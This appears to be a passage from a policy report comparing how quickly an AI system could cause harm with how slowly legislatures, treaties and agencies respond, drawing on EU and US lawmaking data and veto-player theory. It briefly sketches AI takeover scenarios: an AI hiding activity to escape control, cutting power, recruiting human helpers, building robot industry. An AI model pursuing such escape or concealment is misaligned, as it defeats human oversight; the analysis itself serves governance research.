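| Making a weapon that needs new equipment or laboratory work | Deliveries, experiments, production | Months or longer |
| Replacing the people who run power stations and chip factories | Construction, mining, robots | Years |

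Premise 1 of the argument from speed, that AI systems could complete a harmful course of action quickly, is therefore well supported in the case of digital attacks. The support gets weaker further down the table.

Some actions with large physical effects are still among the fastest, because people have already done the physical work. Engineers spent decades building electricity grids and connecting their controls to computers. An intruder who reached those controls could cut the power in seconds. Repair crews might restore it within days, though, so a fast attack would not necessarily do permanent damage.

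Running many copies of an AI system helps less with persuasion than with programming. The system could hold thousands of conversations at once, as someone suggested in reply to Critch, and move on whenever a person refused. It would probably find a willing helper sooner that way, but people wouldn't read faster or trust a stranger more quickly, and elections would still take place as scheduled.

Becoming fully independent of humans would take an AI system the longest. Its chips need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, all of which people currently provide. If the system killed or disabled those people in its first week, it would soon stop working too. To survive without them, it would first need robots that can mine, build and repair, and factories to make more of these robots. Forethought thinks such an industrial base could eventually grow very fast without human labour. But people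 would have to help build the first capable robots, so the early stages would be relatively gradual.

The early stages would also be hard to hide, since mines and robot factories are large. But they might not look threatening, because companies would have good commercial reasons to build them, and AI systems might already be designing the robots and managing the workers. A government could watch this expansion for years and regard it only as economic growth.

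## How long laws, treaties and agency rules take

An AI system's harmful actions could take anywhere from hours to years, and the time lawmaking takes varies even more widely. The United States declared war on Japan about a day after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In 1996, the United Nations adopted a treaty banning nuclear test explosions, which is still not in force 30 years later. Premise 2 of the argument from speed is that human institutions respond slowly. Whether it is true depends on which of these cases is the better guide.

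Most published figures cover only the time from a text's formal proposal to its signing. The full response time is longer because it also includes the months or years it takes to notice a problem and draft a proposal, and the time needed to carry out the law after it is signed.

### Ordinary laws and agency rules

In the European Union (EU), the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on the text. They can agree at first reading or in later rounds. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, laws agreed at first reading in 2019–2024 took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39. The averages for the previous five-year term were 18 and 39 months.

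Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi (2025), in *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, counted the days from the Commission's adoption of a proposal to the signing of the law. The 968 proposals that the Council decided between 2010 and 2021 took an average of 586 days, or about 19 months. Regulations, which apply directly in every member state, averaged 555 days. Directives averaged 759, and national governments then needed more time to write them into their own law. Proposals on which no advisory body gave an opinion averaged 440 days, while those with four such opinions averaged 993. Complicated proposals probably attract more opinions and would take longer anyway.

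In the United States, the time from a bill's introduction to its enactment can understate or overstate how long lawmaking takes. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that a bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. A proposal that fails in four Congresses and passes 100 days after its fifth introduction therefore counts as a 100-day law. Congress also sometimes replaces the whole text of an old bill with something new. By this measure, the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, took 428 days because senators put it into a January 2019 bill about a tax on health insurance. The 2008 bank rescue took 574 days because it was put into a bill about insurance cover for mental illness. Congress wrote and passed the relief and rescue provisions in about two weeks each.

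The last formal steps are short. After both chambers approve a final compromise text, clerks prepare it and deliver it to the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval* (2022) reports that this took no more than 11 days on average in any year from 1989 to 2022. The President then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Most of the delay comes earlier, because committees receive far more bills than they can consider and many bills they approve never reach a vote.

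Federal agencies write detailed rules under existing laws, but this is not always faster than passing a new law. An agency normally publishes a draft, collects public comments and then issues a final rule. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Workplace safety rules are known to be slow, so this average is too high for agencies in general. An agency can skip public comments if it has good cause, such as an emergency.

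### Treaties

Governments have to negotiate a treaty, and then enough of them have to ratify it, which usually requires approval at home. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had trouble with both. Negotiations ran from 1993 to 1996, according to Global Issues' *Security Council marks 25th anniversary of Test Ban Treaty* (2021). They ended without the unanimity the negotiating body required, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote on 10 September 1996, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts.

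The nuclear test ban treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 listed states, all with nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it. In September 2026, nine of the 44 had still not done so, including the United States, China and India, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The number of missing states can also rise, because a state can revoke its ratification. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

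A treaty can have effects before it is in force. Peace and Health Blog describes the nuclear test ban treaty as functioning, because all its signatories comply with it and a worldwide network already monitors for nuclear explosions. The treaty did not stop North Korea, which never signed it and tested six nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017.

Korula's *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (1992) examined 61 environmental treaties from 1972 to 1992 and found that European states took an average of 4.2 years from a treaty's adoption until it was in force for them. A study Korula cites, of 33 agreements over seven decades, found an average of 5.8 years. The communist governments of Eastern Europe took about as long as Western ones, although Korula had expected them to be quicker because their parliaments approved whatever the ruling party wanted.

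Individual treaties vary widely in how long they take to enter into force. According to a table by Knowledge Ecology International, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which needed 20 countries to join, took nine months. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35 and took almost 11 years.

A treaty can also be fast from start to finish. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later, and it entered into force on 27 October, 184 days after the explosion. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial nuclear test ban after ten days of talks in Moscow, and it was in force within three months. But they had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

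### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, shows how much time can pass before and after a vote. It bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and the control of power grids, and sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and from Digital Policy Alert for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the Act.

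| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| May 2023 | Commission asks standards bodies for technical standards by April 2025 | 25 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | 32 |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act | 38 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans apply | 45 |
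| April and August 2025 | Standards bodies miss the original deadline and then the extended one | 48–52 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus, including a delay to the high-risk rules | 55 |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force | 63 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 63 |
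| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban applies, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children | 67 |
| 2 August 2027 | Each country should have a supervised testing scheme | 75 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The EU AI Act took 1,149 days from proposal to signature, about twice the EU average, and its last rules will apply more than seven years after the proposal. The rules most relevant to loss of control came sooner. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that makers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of human control, and that the Commission began enforcing these duties in August 2026. That was still more than five years after the original proposal,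 which had no chapter on such models.

Much of the later delay came from implementation. Companies that follow official technical standards can presume that they comply with the Act, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Standards bodies were still writing the others, and faster voting in 2023 or 2024 would not have produced them any sooner.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement mostly gave the EU more time and left the Act's real faults in place. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, not that Europe restrains AI too slowly.

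### The pacing problem

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models to a text built around particular uses. Legal scholars call this the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than its regulation. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on technology law, describes the resulting choice as regulating without enough facts or doing nothing.

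*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can still shape it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because lawmakers would still have to guess at effects nobody had yet seen.

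Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". They report that in early 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If task length kept tripling every year, it would grow almost sixfold in the 586 days an average EU law takes to go from proposal to signature, so legislators would have drafted the law with much weaker systems in mind.

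In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years. One respondent disagreed that law always lags and pointed out that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law are "technology neutral", meaning that they apply to new technologies as well as existing ones.

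Neutral wording helps a law keep up with new technology, but it has limits. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, the drafters of the US Copyright Act of 1976 aimed for neutrality and still failed to foresee the disputes over home video recorders and streaming. The paper also observes that courts applying broadly worded laws usually respond faster than legislatures when the facts change. An existing broad law can therefore shorten the response even if its drafters never imagined the threat.

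### What the averages leave out

Average times to enactment, such as 586 days, count only bills that passed. If legislators introduce ten bills on the same day, and two pass after a year while eight never pass, the average is one year even though four in five bills failed. The odds are worse in the US Congress, where only a few per cent of bills become law.

The treaty averages have the same flaw because they count only treaties that have entered into force. Korula left out the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention because it was not yet in force. It entered into force in 1994, after 12 years, and would have raised the average. The nuclear test ban treaty cannot be counted because it has not entered into force. In the EU, much of the selection happens before a law is proposed because, as Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi notes, the Commission seldom proposes laws it expects to fail.

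How long a measure takes depends on the priority it gets as well as on how fast government can work. A bill that takes two years may get two weeks of actual work and spend the rest waiting. Politicians also sometimes delay on purpose. In October 1991, Senate leaders kept a finished bill on unemployment benefits from the President for eight days, hoping to gather enough votes to override a veto.

The EU can legislate faster when it has to meet a deadline, as it did with the Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final law is dated 8 July 2026, 231 days after the proposal. The AI Act itself took five times as long. The Omnibus was a simpler law, but lawmakers also had a strong reason to hurry because the high-risk rules were about to apply. It entered into force six days before they would have. In March 2020, the EU took only 17 days to pass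 a regulation that released regional funds for the response to COVID.

Leaving out failed proposals makes institutions look faster than they are, but counting the waiting time makes them look slower than they could be in an emergency.

### Laws passed in days

Four American laws show how fast a legislature can act. The table gives the time each took, counted from the start of the acute crisis and from an earlier warning. Historians could defend other dates for the warnings.

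| Law | Earlier warning | Acute crisis | Signed | Days from warning | Time from crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war on Japan | US Navy sends a "war warning", 27 November 1941 | Attack on Pearl Harbor, 7 December | 8 December 1941 | 11 | 27 hours |
| Emergency Banking Act | Michigan closes its banks, 14 February 1933 | President Roosevelt closes all banks, 6 March | 9 March 1933 | 23 | 3 days |
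| Bank rescue law | BNP Paribas freezes three investment funds, 9 August 2007 | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 421 | 18 days |
| CARES Act | World Health Organization learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | US declares a national emergency, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 87 | 14 days |

All four are very fast when measured from the acute crisis. Response latency starts at the earlier warning, though, and by that measure the bank rescue took over a year. The declaration of war came after the last Japanese aircraft had left Hawaii, too late to stop the attack. It was still useful because the war could be won, but a law passed 27 hours after an irreversible loss of control would not be useful in that way.

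These laws also took time to carry out after they were signed. Banks began to reopen four days after the 1933 law. The Treasury first bought shares in banks 25 days after the 2008 law, and the first CARES Act payments reached households after about two weeks.

All four laws followed a crisis that everyone could see, such as burning ships or closed banks. An AI threat might not cause a visible crisis, since a system trying to escape human control would have reason to hide. An attack that cut off electricity would be obvious, but investigators might need days to establish that an AI system was responsible.

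Short or already drafted text also helped, to varying degrees. A declaration of war needs only a few lines. In 1933, Treasury officials from the previous administration already had drafts of the banking bill, and the House passed it after 40 minutes of debate with only one copy in the chamber. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury staff had written a plan for rescuing banks. The CARES Act had the least preparation, but it could build on existing programmes such as unemployment insurance. Governments can also prepare texts for AI emergencies, and bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act are a start, but it is difficult to know which emergency to write for.

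Leaders of both parties supported all four laws, but the House still rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008. It passed an amended version four days later, after share prices had plunged. Leaders might agree as quickly about an AI system that was visibly attacking the country. They would probably take longer if the evidence was disputed, or if the remedy was to shut down services that businesses and hospitals depended on.

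These four cases indicate how quickly an institution can act when nothing else has priority, while the averages indicate how long it usually takes when a subject has to compete with everything else. The cases were selected because they were fast, so they don't show how often emergency lawmaking works, but they do show that legislatures can sometimes act in less than months.

Even the fastest law in the table, which took 27 hours, is too slow for the fastest attacks. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over a simulated company network in about 15 hours. Responders to an attack like that can use only the powers they already have.

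A threat that developed over weeks would leave time for an emergency law if legislators recognised the emergency. If it developed over years without a visible crisis, the typical time to pass a law would be the better guide. With three years' warning, an average EU law could be signed in time if the Commission proposed it within the first 17 months. A law that took as long as the AI Act would be too late even if the Commission proposed it on the first day.

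## How veto players and consensus rules lengthen a response

Some laws take years and others take a day, partly because of how many people have to agree to them and how much their aims differ. Any one of the 44 states listed in the nuclear test ban treaty can keep it out of force by not ratifying it. The 1933 banking law needed the consent of the House, the Senate and the President, and got all three in one day because they wanted much the same thing.

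In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change current policy. In his theory, the more veto players there are, and the more their aims differ, the harder it is to change policy.

### Who can block a change

A constitution creates some of the veto players. In the United States they are the House, the Senate and the President, while in Greece a single chamber can change the law. Party politics adds others. If a coalition government needs all three of its parties for a majority, each party is a veto player.

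Procedural rules can also create a veto. The US Senate passes bills by simple majority, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 of its 100 votes, so the minority party can usually block them. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses this rule to explain David Mayhew's finding that the United States passed about as many important laws when the two parties shared power as when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. If important bills need support from both parties in either case, it matters less which party holds the presidency.

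Politicians can sometimes get around a veto player. When French President François Mitterrand refused to sign a right-wing government's ordinances, the government put the same measures through Parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

### The policies everyone prefers

Tsebelis measures the room for change by the "winset", the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the present one. Suppose AI policy runs from 0 (no regulation) to 100 (the strictest possible), the present policy is 20, and each player prefers policies closer to its own ideal. A player whose ideal is 30 is 10 points from the present policy, so it will accept anything between 20 and 40.

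| Veto players' ideal policies | Policies they all prefer to 20 |
|---|---|
| 70 | 20 to 100 |
| 50 and 70 | 20 to 80 |
| 30 and 70 | 20 to 40 |
| 30, 50 and 70 | 20 to 40 |
| 10 and 70 | None |

As the two players move apart, the winset shrinks and eventually disappears. The player at 10 wants less regulation than there is now and the other wants more, so no change can please both. Adding a player at 50 to those at 30 and 70 makes no difference, because it likes everything that both of the others like. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". An agreement among 100 governments is therefore not necessarily harder to reach than one among ten if the extra 90 hold views in between, and one outlier can do more to prevent agreement than dozens of moderates.

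Veto players' ideal policies can also change. If an AI attack shifted the players at 10 and 70 to 50 and 100, they would go from agreeing on nothing to both accepting anything from 20 to 80. Tsebelis allows for large policy changes when all the veto players want to move far in the same direction. This helps explain how legislatures passed emergency laws within days of Pearl Harbor or the 2008 bank failures. An AI system that hid its activity would not change the players' ideal policies.

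Voting rules determine how many players can block a change. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, give the example of seven governments at positions 1 to 7 on a line. Under unanimity, no policy between 1 and 7 can change, because any move would leave at least one government worse off. If five votes are enough, only policies between 3 and 5 cannot change.

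When veto players cannot agree, courts and agencies may act in their place. Tsebelis argues that they gain this freedom because a divided legislature cannot overrule them. Until the mid-1980s, EU governments mostly decided by unanimity, and much of European integration came through rulings of the European Court of Justice.

### From whether to how long

Tsebelis's theory predicts whether a policy can change but does not directly predict how long the change will take. In the simplest version, players who know one another's preferences either agree at once or never agree. Schulz and König call the step from the theory to duration a conjecture. They reason that when a proposal lacks support, the governments that want it offer concessions on other subjects, and this bargaining takes time. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, also notes that applying the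 theory to duration requires further assumptions.

A simple model of repeated voting shows how large the effect could be. Suppose several bodies vote once a month on a countermeasure. Each agrees with probability 0.8, independently of the others and of its own earlier votes. Then:

average number of votes = 1 ÷ probability that a single vote succeeds

With five bodies and a unanimity rule, a vote succeeds with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33, so agreement takes 3.1 votes on average.

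| Rule | Chance that one vote succeeds | Average number of votes | Chance of no agreement after six votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 5 | 33% | 3.1 | 9% |
| All of 10 | 11% | 9.3 | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 1.4 | 0.03% |
| 8 of 10 | 68% | 1.5 | 0.1% |

Doubling the number of bodies triples the average wait when all of them must agree, but barely changes it when four-fifths are enough. If the warning window were six months, ten bodies under a unanimity rule would miss it about half the time, even if each one voted yes four times out of five.

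Real bodies do not vote independently. They see the same news and talk to one another, so they often come to approve a measure at the same time. If all ten always voted the same way, they would act like one body and need only 1.25 votes on average. The table therefore exaggerates the delay when a shared shock drives the decision.

Treating each vote as independent of the last understates the delay when a refusal has a lasting cause. A government that rejects a shutdown order because its economy depends on the data centres will probably reject it again next month. If five governments must all agree, and each has a fixed position with an independent 80 per cent chance of being in favour, there is a 33 per cent chance that the first vote succeeds and a 67 per cent chance that no vote ever does. Governments may also refuse in order to win concessions from the others, who need their vote.

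In the EU lawmaking records that Schulz and König examined, a proposal's chance of adoption changed over time. For regulations and decisions, it peaked after about 45 days and then fell quickly towards zero. Most of these proposals either passed early or stalled, which suggests that lasting disagreements matter more than bad luck in a particular vote.

### What happened in the European Union

The EU is a good place to study voting rules because the same governments decide some proposals by unanimity and others by qualified majority, which requires well over half the votes. In 1987 the Single European Act made majority voting much more common. Tsebelis points out that the EU then passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years.

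Schulz and König tested the effect on all 5,183 usable Commission proposals for binding law from 1984 to 1994, following them until the end of 1995. By then the Council had decided 3,708. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for undecided proposals, which an average time to enactment would leave out.

By one estimate, proposals under unanimity stayed pending 4.8 times as long as those under majority voting, and giving the European Parliament a formal role made proposals take 3.9 times as long. Majority voting improved a proposal's chance of adoption only for about the first 300 days. After that, the chance was about the same under either rule.

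The estimate of 4.8 is probably a poor guide to emergencies. More than two-thirds of the proposals were about agriculture or trade, and many made only small adjustments to existing law. The EU also tends to require unanimity on the subjects governments guard most closely, such as taxes. Schulz and König adjusted for broad policy areas, but some of the difference may still come from the subjects rather than the voting rule.

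*Divergence or convergence?* (König, 2007) extended the data to 9,131 proposals made up to the end of 1998 and added a measure of disagreement: the distance between the two most extreme national governments, based on the election manifestos of their parties. This measure fits Tsebelis's theory, in which governments between the extremes add no further constraint. Proposals on agriculture, trade and the internal market took longer when the extremes were further apart. Majority voting again sped up decisions. The Parliament's involvement slowed them only modestly, much less than in the earlier study, so the exact multipliers deserve little confidence.

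Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, argued that methodological problems made the conclusions of four earlier studies unreliable. One dispute was about how to model the passage of time. If a voting rule strongly affects new proposals but has no effect on old ones, a model that assumes a constant effect will give a misleading answer. Golub reanalyzed data on 1,669 directives using a model he considered more suitable.

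Golub still found that majority voting sped up decisions, while extreme differences between governments and greater powers for the Parliament slowed them. König replied that directives are only a small part of EU law and are not always more controversial than regulations. The two disagreed sharply about methods but largely agreed on the direction of these main effects.

Golub also found that enlargement sped up EU decision-making, whereas a simple count of veto players would predict a slowdown. Absorption could explain why new members didn't slow decisions, if their views lay between those of existing members, but it doesn't explain why decisions sped up.

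A more recent study casts doubt on whether the voting rule itself slows lawmaking. Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, analysed 1,124 directives that the EU adopted between 1990 and 2019. They found that after 2004, whether the Council used unanimity or qualified majority made no difference to how long a directive took. The arrival of ten new members in 2004 had no significant effect either.

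One possible reason is that EU governments usually seek consensus even when they could outvote one another, so the formal rule changes little. But the study covers only directives that passed, so it omits any proposals that a veto blocked, and blocking proposals is the effect that Tsebelis's theory predicts most directly. The result therefore shows that successful directives were no slower under unanimity, but unanimity may still have stopped others.

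Lawmaking can be slow even under majority voting. The EU AI Act took over three years to pass, although no single government could veto it.

### When veto players do less harm

In *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*, Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2008) dispute the claim that more veto players make a country less able to adapt. They start from the fact that politicians deal with one another repeatedly, so a party may accept a loss this year if it trusts the others to help it next year.

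In one model, a different group needs the public budget each year, and everyone benefits a little when the money goes to that group. One party proposes how to spend it, and the other veto players must accept. The proposer is tempted to keep the money, but everyone knows that cooperation will end for good if the veto players allow it. To get their consent, the proposer must therefore pay each of them enough to make up for the loss of future cooperation.

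Suppose there are ten parties and a budget of 100 million. With suitable numbers in the model, each party values continued cooperation at 36 million and gets a benefit worth 10 million when the money goes where it is needed. If there is one other veto player, the proposer can pay it 36 million and keep 64 million, more than the 46 million it would get from cooperating. If there are two others, paying both leaves only 28 million, so the proposer cooperates. In this example, the extra veto player prevents a selfish decision and helps the country respond to need.

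Scartascini and colleagues also compared about 130 countries. In five of six regressions, countries with more veto players or stronger checks on their leaders had significantly more adaptable policies. The adaptability measures were mostly surveys and ratings of how well governments respond to problems, not how quickly. The comparison cannot establish cause, since well-run countries may develop both strong checks and capable governments. The mechanism also needs time and trust, and governments that had never dealt with one another on AI would have little past cooperation to rely on in their first crisis.

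*Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions* (Andersson and Lindvall 2018) compares governments in which one party rules with those in which two parties must agree. Governments that share power usually do worse in a crisis that needs a large policy change, sometimes do better when a small change is enough, and do better at investments that require sacrifices now for later benefits.

In a crisis, a party may block an emergency measure that it dislikes but would have accepted if it lasted only a year, because it fears that its partner will later veto the repeal.

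Suppose two parties' ideal policies are 30 and 70 on a scale of 100, the present policy is 50, and only a policy of 80 can avert a crisis. By Andersson and Lindvall's formulas, the party at 70, ruling alone, acts if the crisis would reduce the quality of government policy by more than about 0.5 per cent. The party at 30, ruling alone, waits until the harm exceeds 13 per cent, and a coalition waits until it exceeds 15 per cent. Concentrated power therefore helps much more if the willing party holds it than if the reluctant one does.

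The model leaves out the time that bargaining takes, which would be a further disadvantage of shared power. Andersson and Lindvall also cite research finding that countries with more veto players responded less effectively to financial crises. For example, developed countries with many veto players more often failed to defend their currencies, a task in which swift action is especially important.

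Coalitions, however, are better at making investments that pay off later. A single ruling party may lose office before the benefits arrive, and if the two parties want opposite things, it invests only when the benefit is at least twice the cost. In a coalition, both parties expect to share the gains, so they make any investment that is worth more than it costs. Preparing for an AI emergency is this kind of investment, since governments pay for monitoring and rehearsals years before they might need them. Countries whose institutions are slowest in a crisis could therefore be better at preparing for one.

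Outside pressure can also make veto players less of an obstacle. Leibrecht and Scharler (2020), in *Veto players, market discipline, and structural fiscal consolidations*, studied deliberate deficit cuts in 16 Western members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Veto players with different political preferences made such cuts less likely. A ten-point rise on their index of political constraints, about the gap between the United States and Sweden, lowered the probability of a cut in a given year by roughly 11 percentage points. But this effect weakened as investors demanded more interest on a government's bonds relative to American or German ones.

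High unemployment did not have the same effect, so economic trouble alone was not enough. Investors' demands made delay directly and increasingly expensive, and every party in government could see this. A power cut caused by an AI system might create similar pressure, but a warning from researchers about a future model probably would not. The study measured whether governments acted in a given year, not how quickly they reached agreement.

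### Faster rules that keep consent

The voting arithmetic assumes that all the bodies vote again after a failed vote. If each approval stands while the others decide, ten independent bodies reach unanimity in 2.3 rounds on average instead of 9.3. Treaty ratification already works this way, unless a state revokes its ratification. An emergency committee could do the same by letting governments approve a text in writing at any time.

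Informal negotiation before the vote can save time too. Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that a 2007 agreement between EU institutions sped up lawmaking more than most changes to the EU's treaties did. The agreement strengthened the use of "trilogues", in which negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a text before the formal votes. An expiry date could help with the fear that Andersson and Lindvall describe, because an emergency measure that lapses after 90 days ends without the other side's consent.

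The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives its parties two ways to tighten its rules. To add a new chemical, they must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list, they can adopt an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. They must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed countries voting.

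The parties used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, in March 1991, while the amendment took more than two years, until August 1992. States bound by the adjustments had consented to the procedure when they joined the treaty, even if they later disliked a particular decision.

Other agreements change what happens when governments do nothing. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, many technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough states object, so a government that does not respond no longer delays the others. Under the United Nations' "snapback" procedure for sanctions on Iran, a permanent member of the Security Council could veto the continued lifting of sanctions but not their return.

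An AI treaty could use adjustments to lower a limit on computing power or add a safety test, if its original text covered both. Addressing a kind of danger that the text did not cover would still require an amendment and a round of ratifications. Adjustments also take time. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the change normally takes effect six months after official notice of the decision. Governments could choose shorter periods for AI, but they would then have less time to understand what they were agreeing to.

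## What deliberation provides and what haste costs

When governments shorten a procedure, they have less time to understand what they are deciding. People who argue for speed ignore this loss because they treat slowness purely as a defect. Many political writers have disagreed, wanting a fast executive and a slow legislature, and have argued about how to divide the work between them.

### The fast executive and the slow legislature

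The complaint that lawmakers are too slow is more than 300 years old. In *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke observed that an assembly is not always in session, is "usually too numerous, and so too slow", and cannot write laws for every accident. He therefore left the executive prerogative, the power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. A modern equivalent would be disconnecting an innocent company's servers to contain an AI system.

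Locke also saw how this power could grow. People seldom object when a good ruler goes beyond the law, and a worse successor then claims the same freedom as a right. If the ruler and the legislature disagree about whether the ruler has abused prerogative, Locke thought no judge on earth could decide between them. The people could only "appeal to heaven", meaning resistance, which could take longer than any legislation.

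In *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended the proposal to give the United States a single president. He argued that one person acts with more decision, secrecy and speed than a group, and is easier to blame for mistakes. But in a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". He thought disagreement there sometimes blocks good plans, but also encourages care and restrains the majority.

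In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political theorist William Scheuerman fears that this division of labour breaks down as social and economic life speeds up. If more events require quick responses, the executive, as the quickest branch, will tend to gain power at the expense of the others. Leaders also have an incentive to exaggerate or even invent crises. Scheuerman presents this as a plausible explanation for the growth of executive power that still needs systematic testing.

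The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), consider executive leadership in a crisis practically inevitable. They draw on Carl Schmitt, an authoritarian German jurist, who argued that legislatures and courts "come too late". Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to prepare for it. Once it begins, legislatures have too many members and procedures to manage it. According to Posner and Vermeule, executive officials therefore stretch old laws to cover the first days, then ask Congress for new powers and get most of them.

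Even in an emergency, Congress can limit the powers it grants by refusing part of what the executive requests. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked for authority to use force against terrorism in general. Within days, Congress had limited that authority to those connected with the attacks. Six weeks later it passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, but only after members of the President's own party had won an expiry date for some of the new powers. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, finds similar resistance in Britain and rejects the common view that emergency laws give governments unlimited authority.

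Scheuerman also doubts that deliberation has to be slow. In Hamilton's day, representatives travelled for days to meet, and news could take weeks to arrive. Now large numbers of people can exchange views at once, and the executive is a collection of competing agencies rather than one man. Faster communication removes the travelling time, but people still need time to understand a difficult question.

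### What deliberation adds to a decision

Checking a second time finds errors. Stephen Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009) describes two nurses preparing a blood transfusion for his daughter, who was in a coma. One read aloud the blood type on the bag and the other read the type on her chart. Then they swapped and did it again. They took the extra time because people make more mistakes under pressure.

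Holmes was answering the claim that presidents need freedom from rules in an emergency. National emergencies vary more than transfusions do, but he argues that people fail in similar ways in both, by freezing, panicking or concentrating on one danger and missing another. The nurses' check was also quick because they had rehearsed it, so a check designed beforehand need not add much delay.

In 2008, Congress improved the Treasury's bank rescue plan in two weeks. The Treasury had asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with no review by the courts. Congress added oversight and a power to buy shares in banks, which the administration had not requested. The Treasury soon changed course and put money directly into banks. It could switch so easily because Congress had given it a second option, though Posner and Vermeule treat the change as evidence that the executive chose the policy.

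Deliberation also lets officials hear from the people a decision will affect. In February 1942, ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed the order that led to the internment of Japanese Americans. The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) recounts that the government locked up more than 120,000 people, including children, and that the Supreme Court accepted this essentially on the President's word. The government held no individual hearings before removing them from their homes. Congress apologised in 1988. Haste was only part of the problem, since officials had had ten weeks to begin hearings. In an AI emergency, hospital staff might know which servers their patients depended on, and officials would have to ask them before ordering a shutdown.

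Consent makes people more likely to comply. In 1765, the British Parliament imposed a stamp tax on the American colonies, which elected none of its members. By the day the tax took effect, protesters had forced nearly all the stamp distributors to resign, and Parliament repealed it the following March. An order to shut down data centres would likewise depend on the compliance of the companies that run them. If two days of consultation cut implementation from 14 days to five, the response would finish a week sooner. Consultation can backfire, though. Hamilton noted that people often oppose plans they had no part in making, but that those who were consulted and disagreed may feel bound in honour to defeat the plan.

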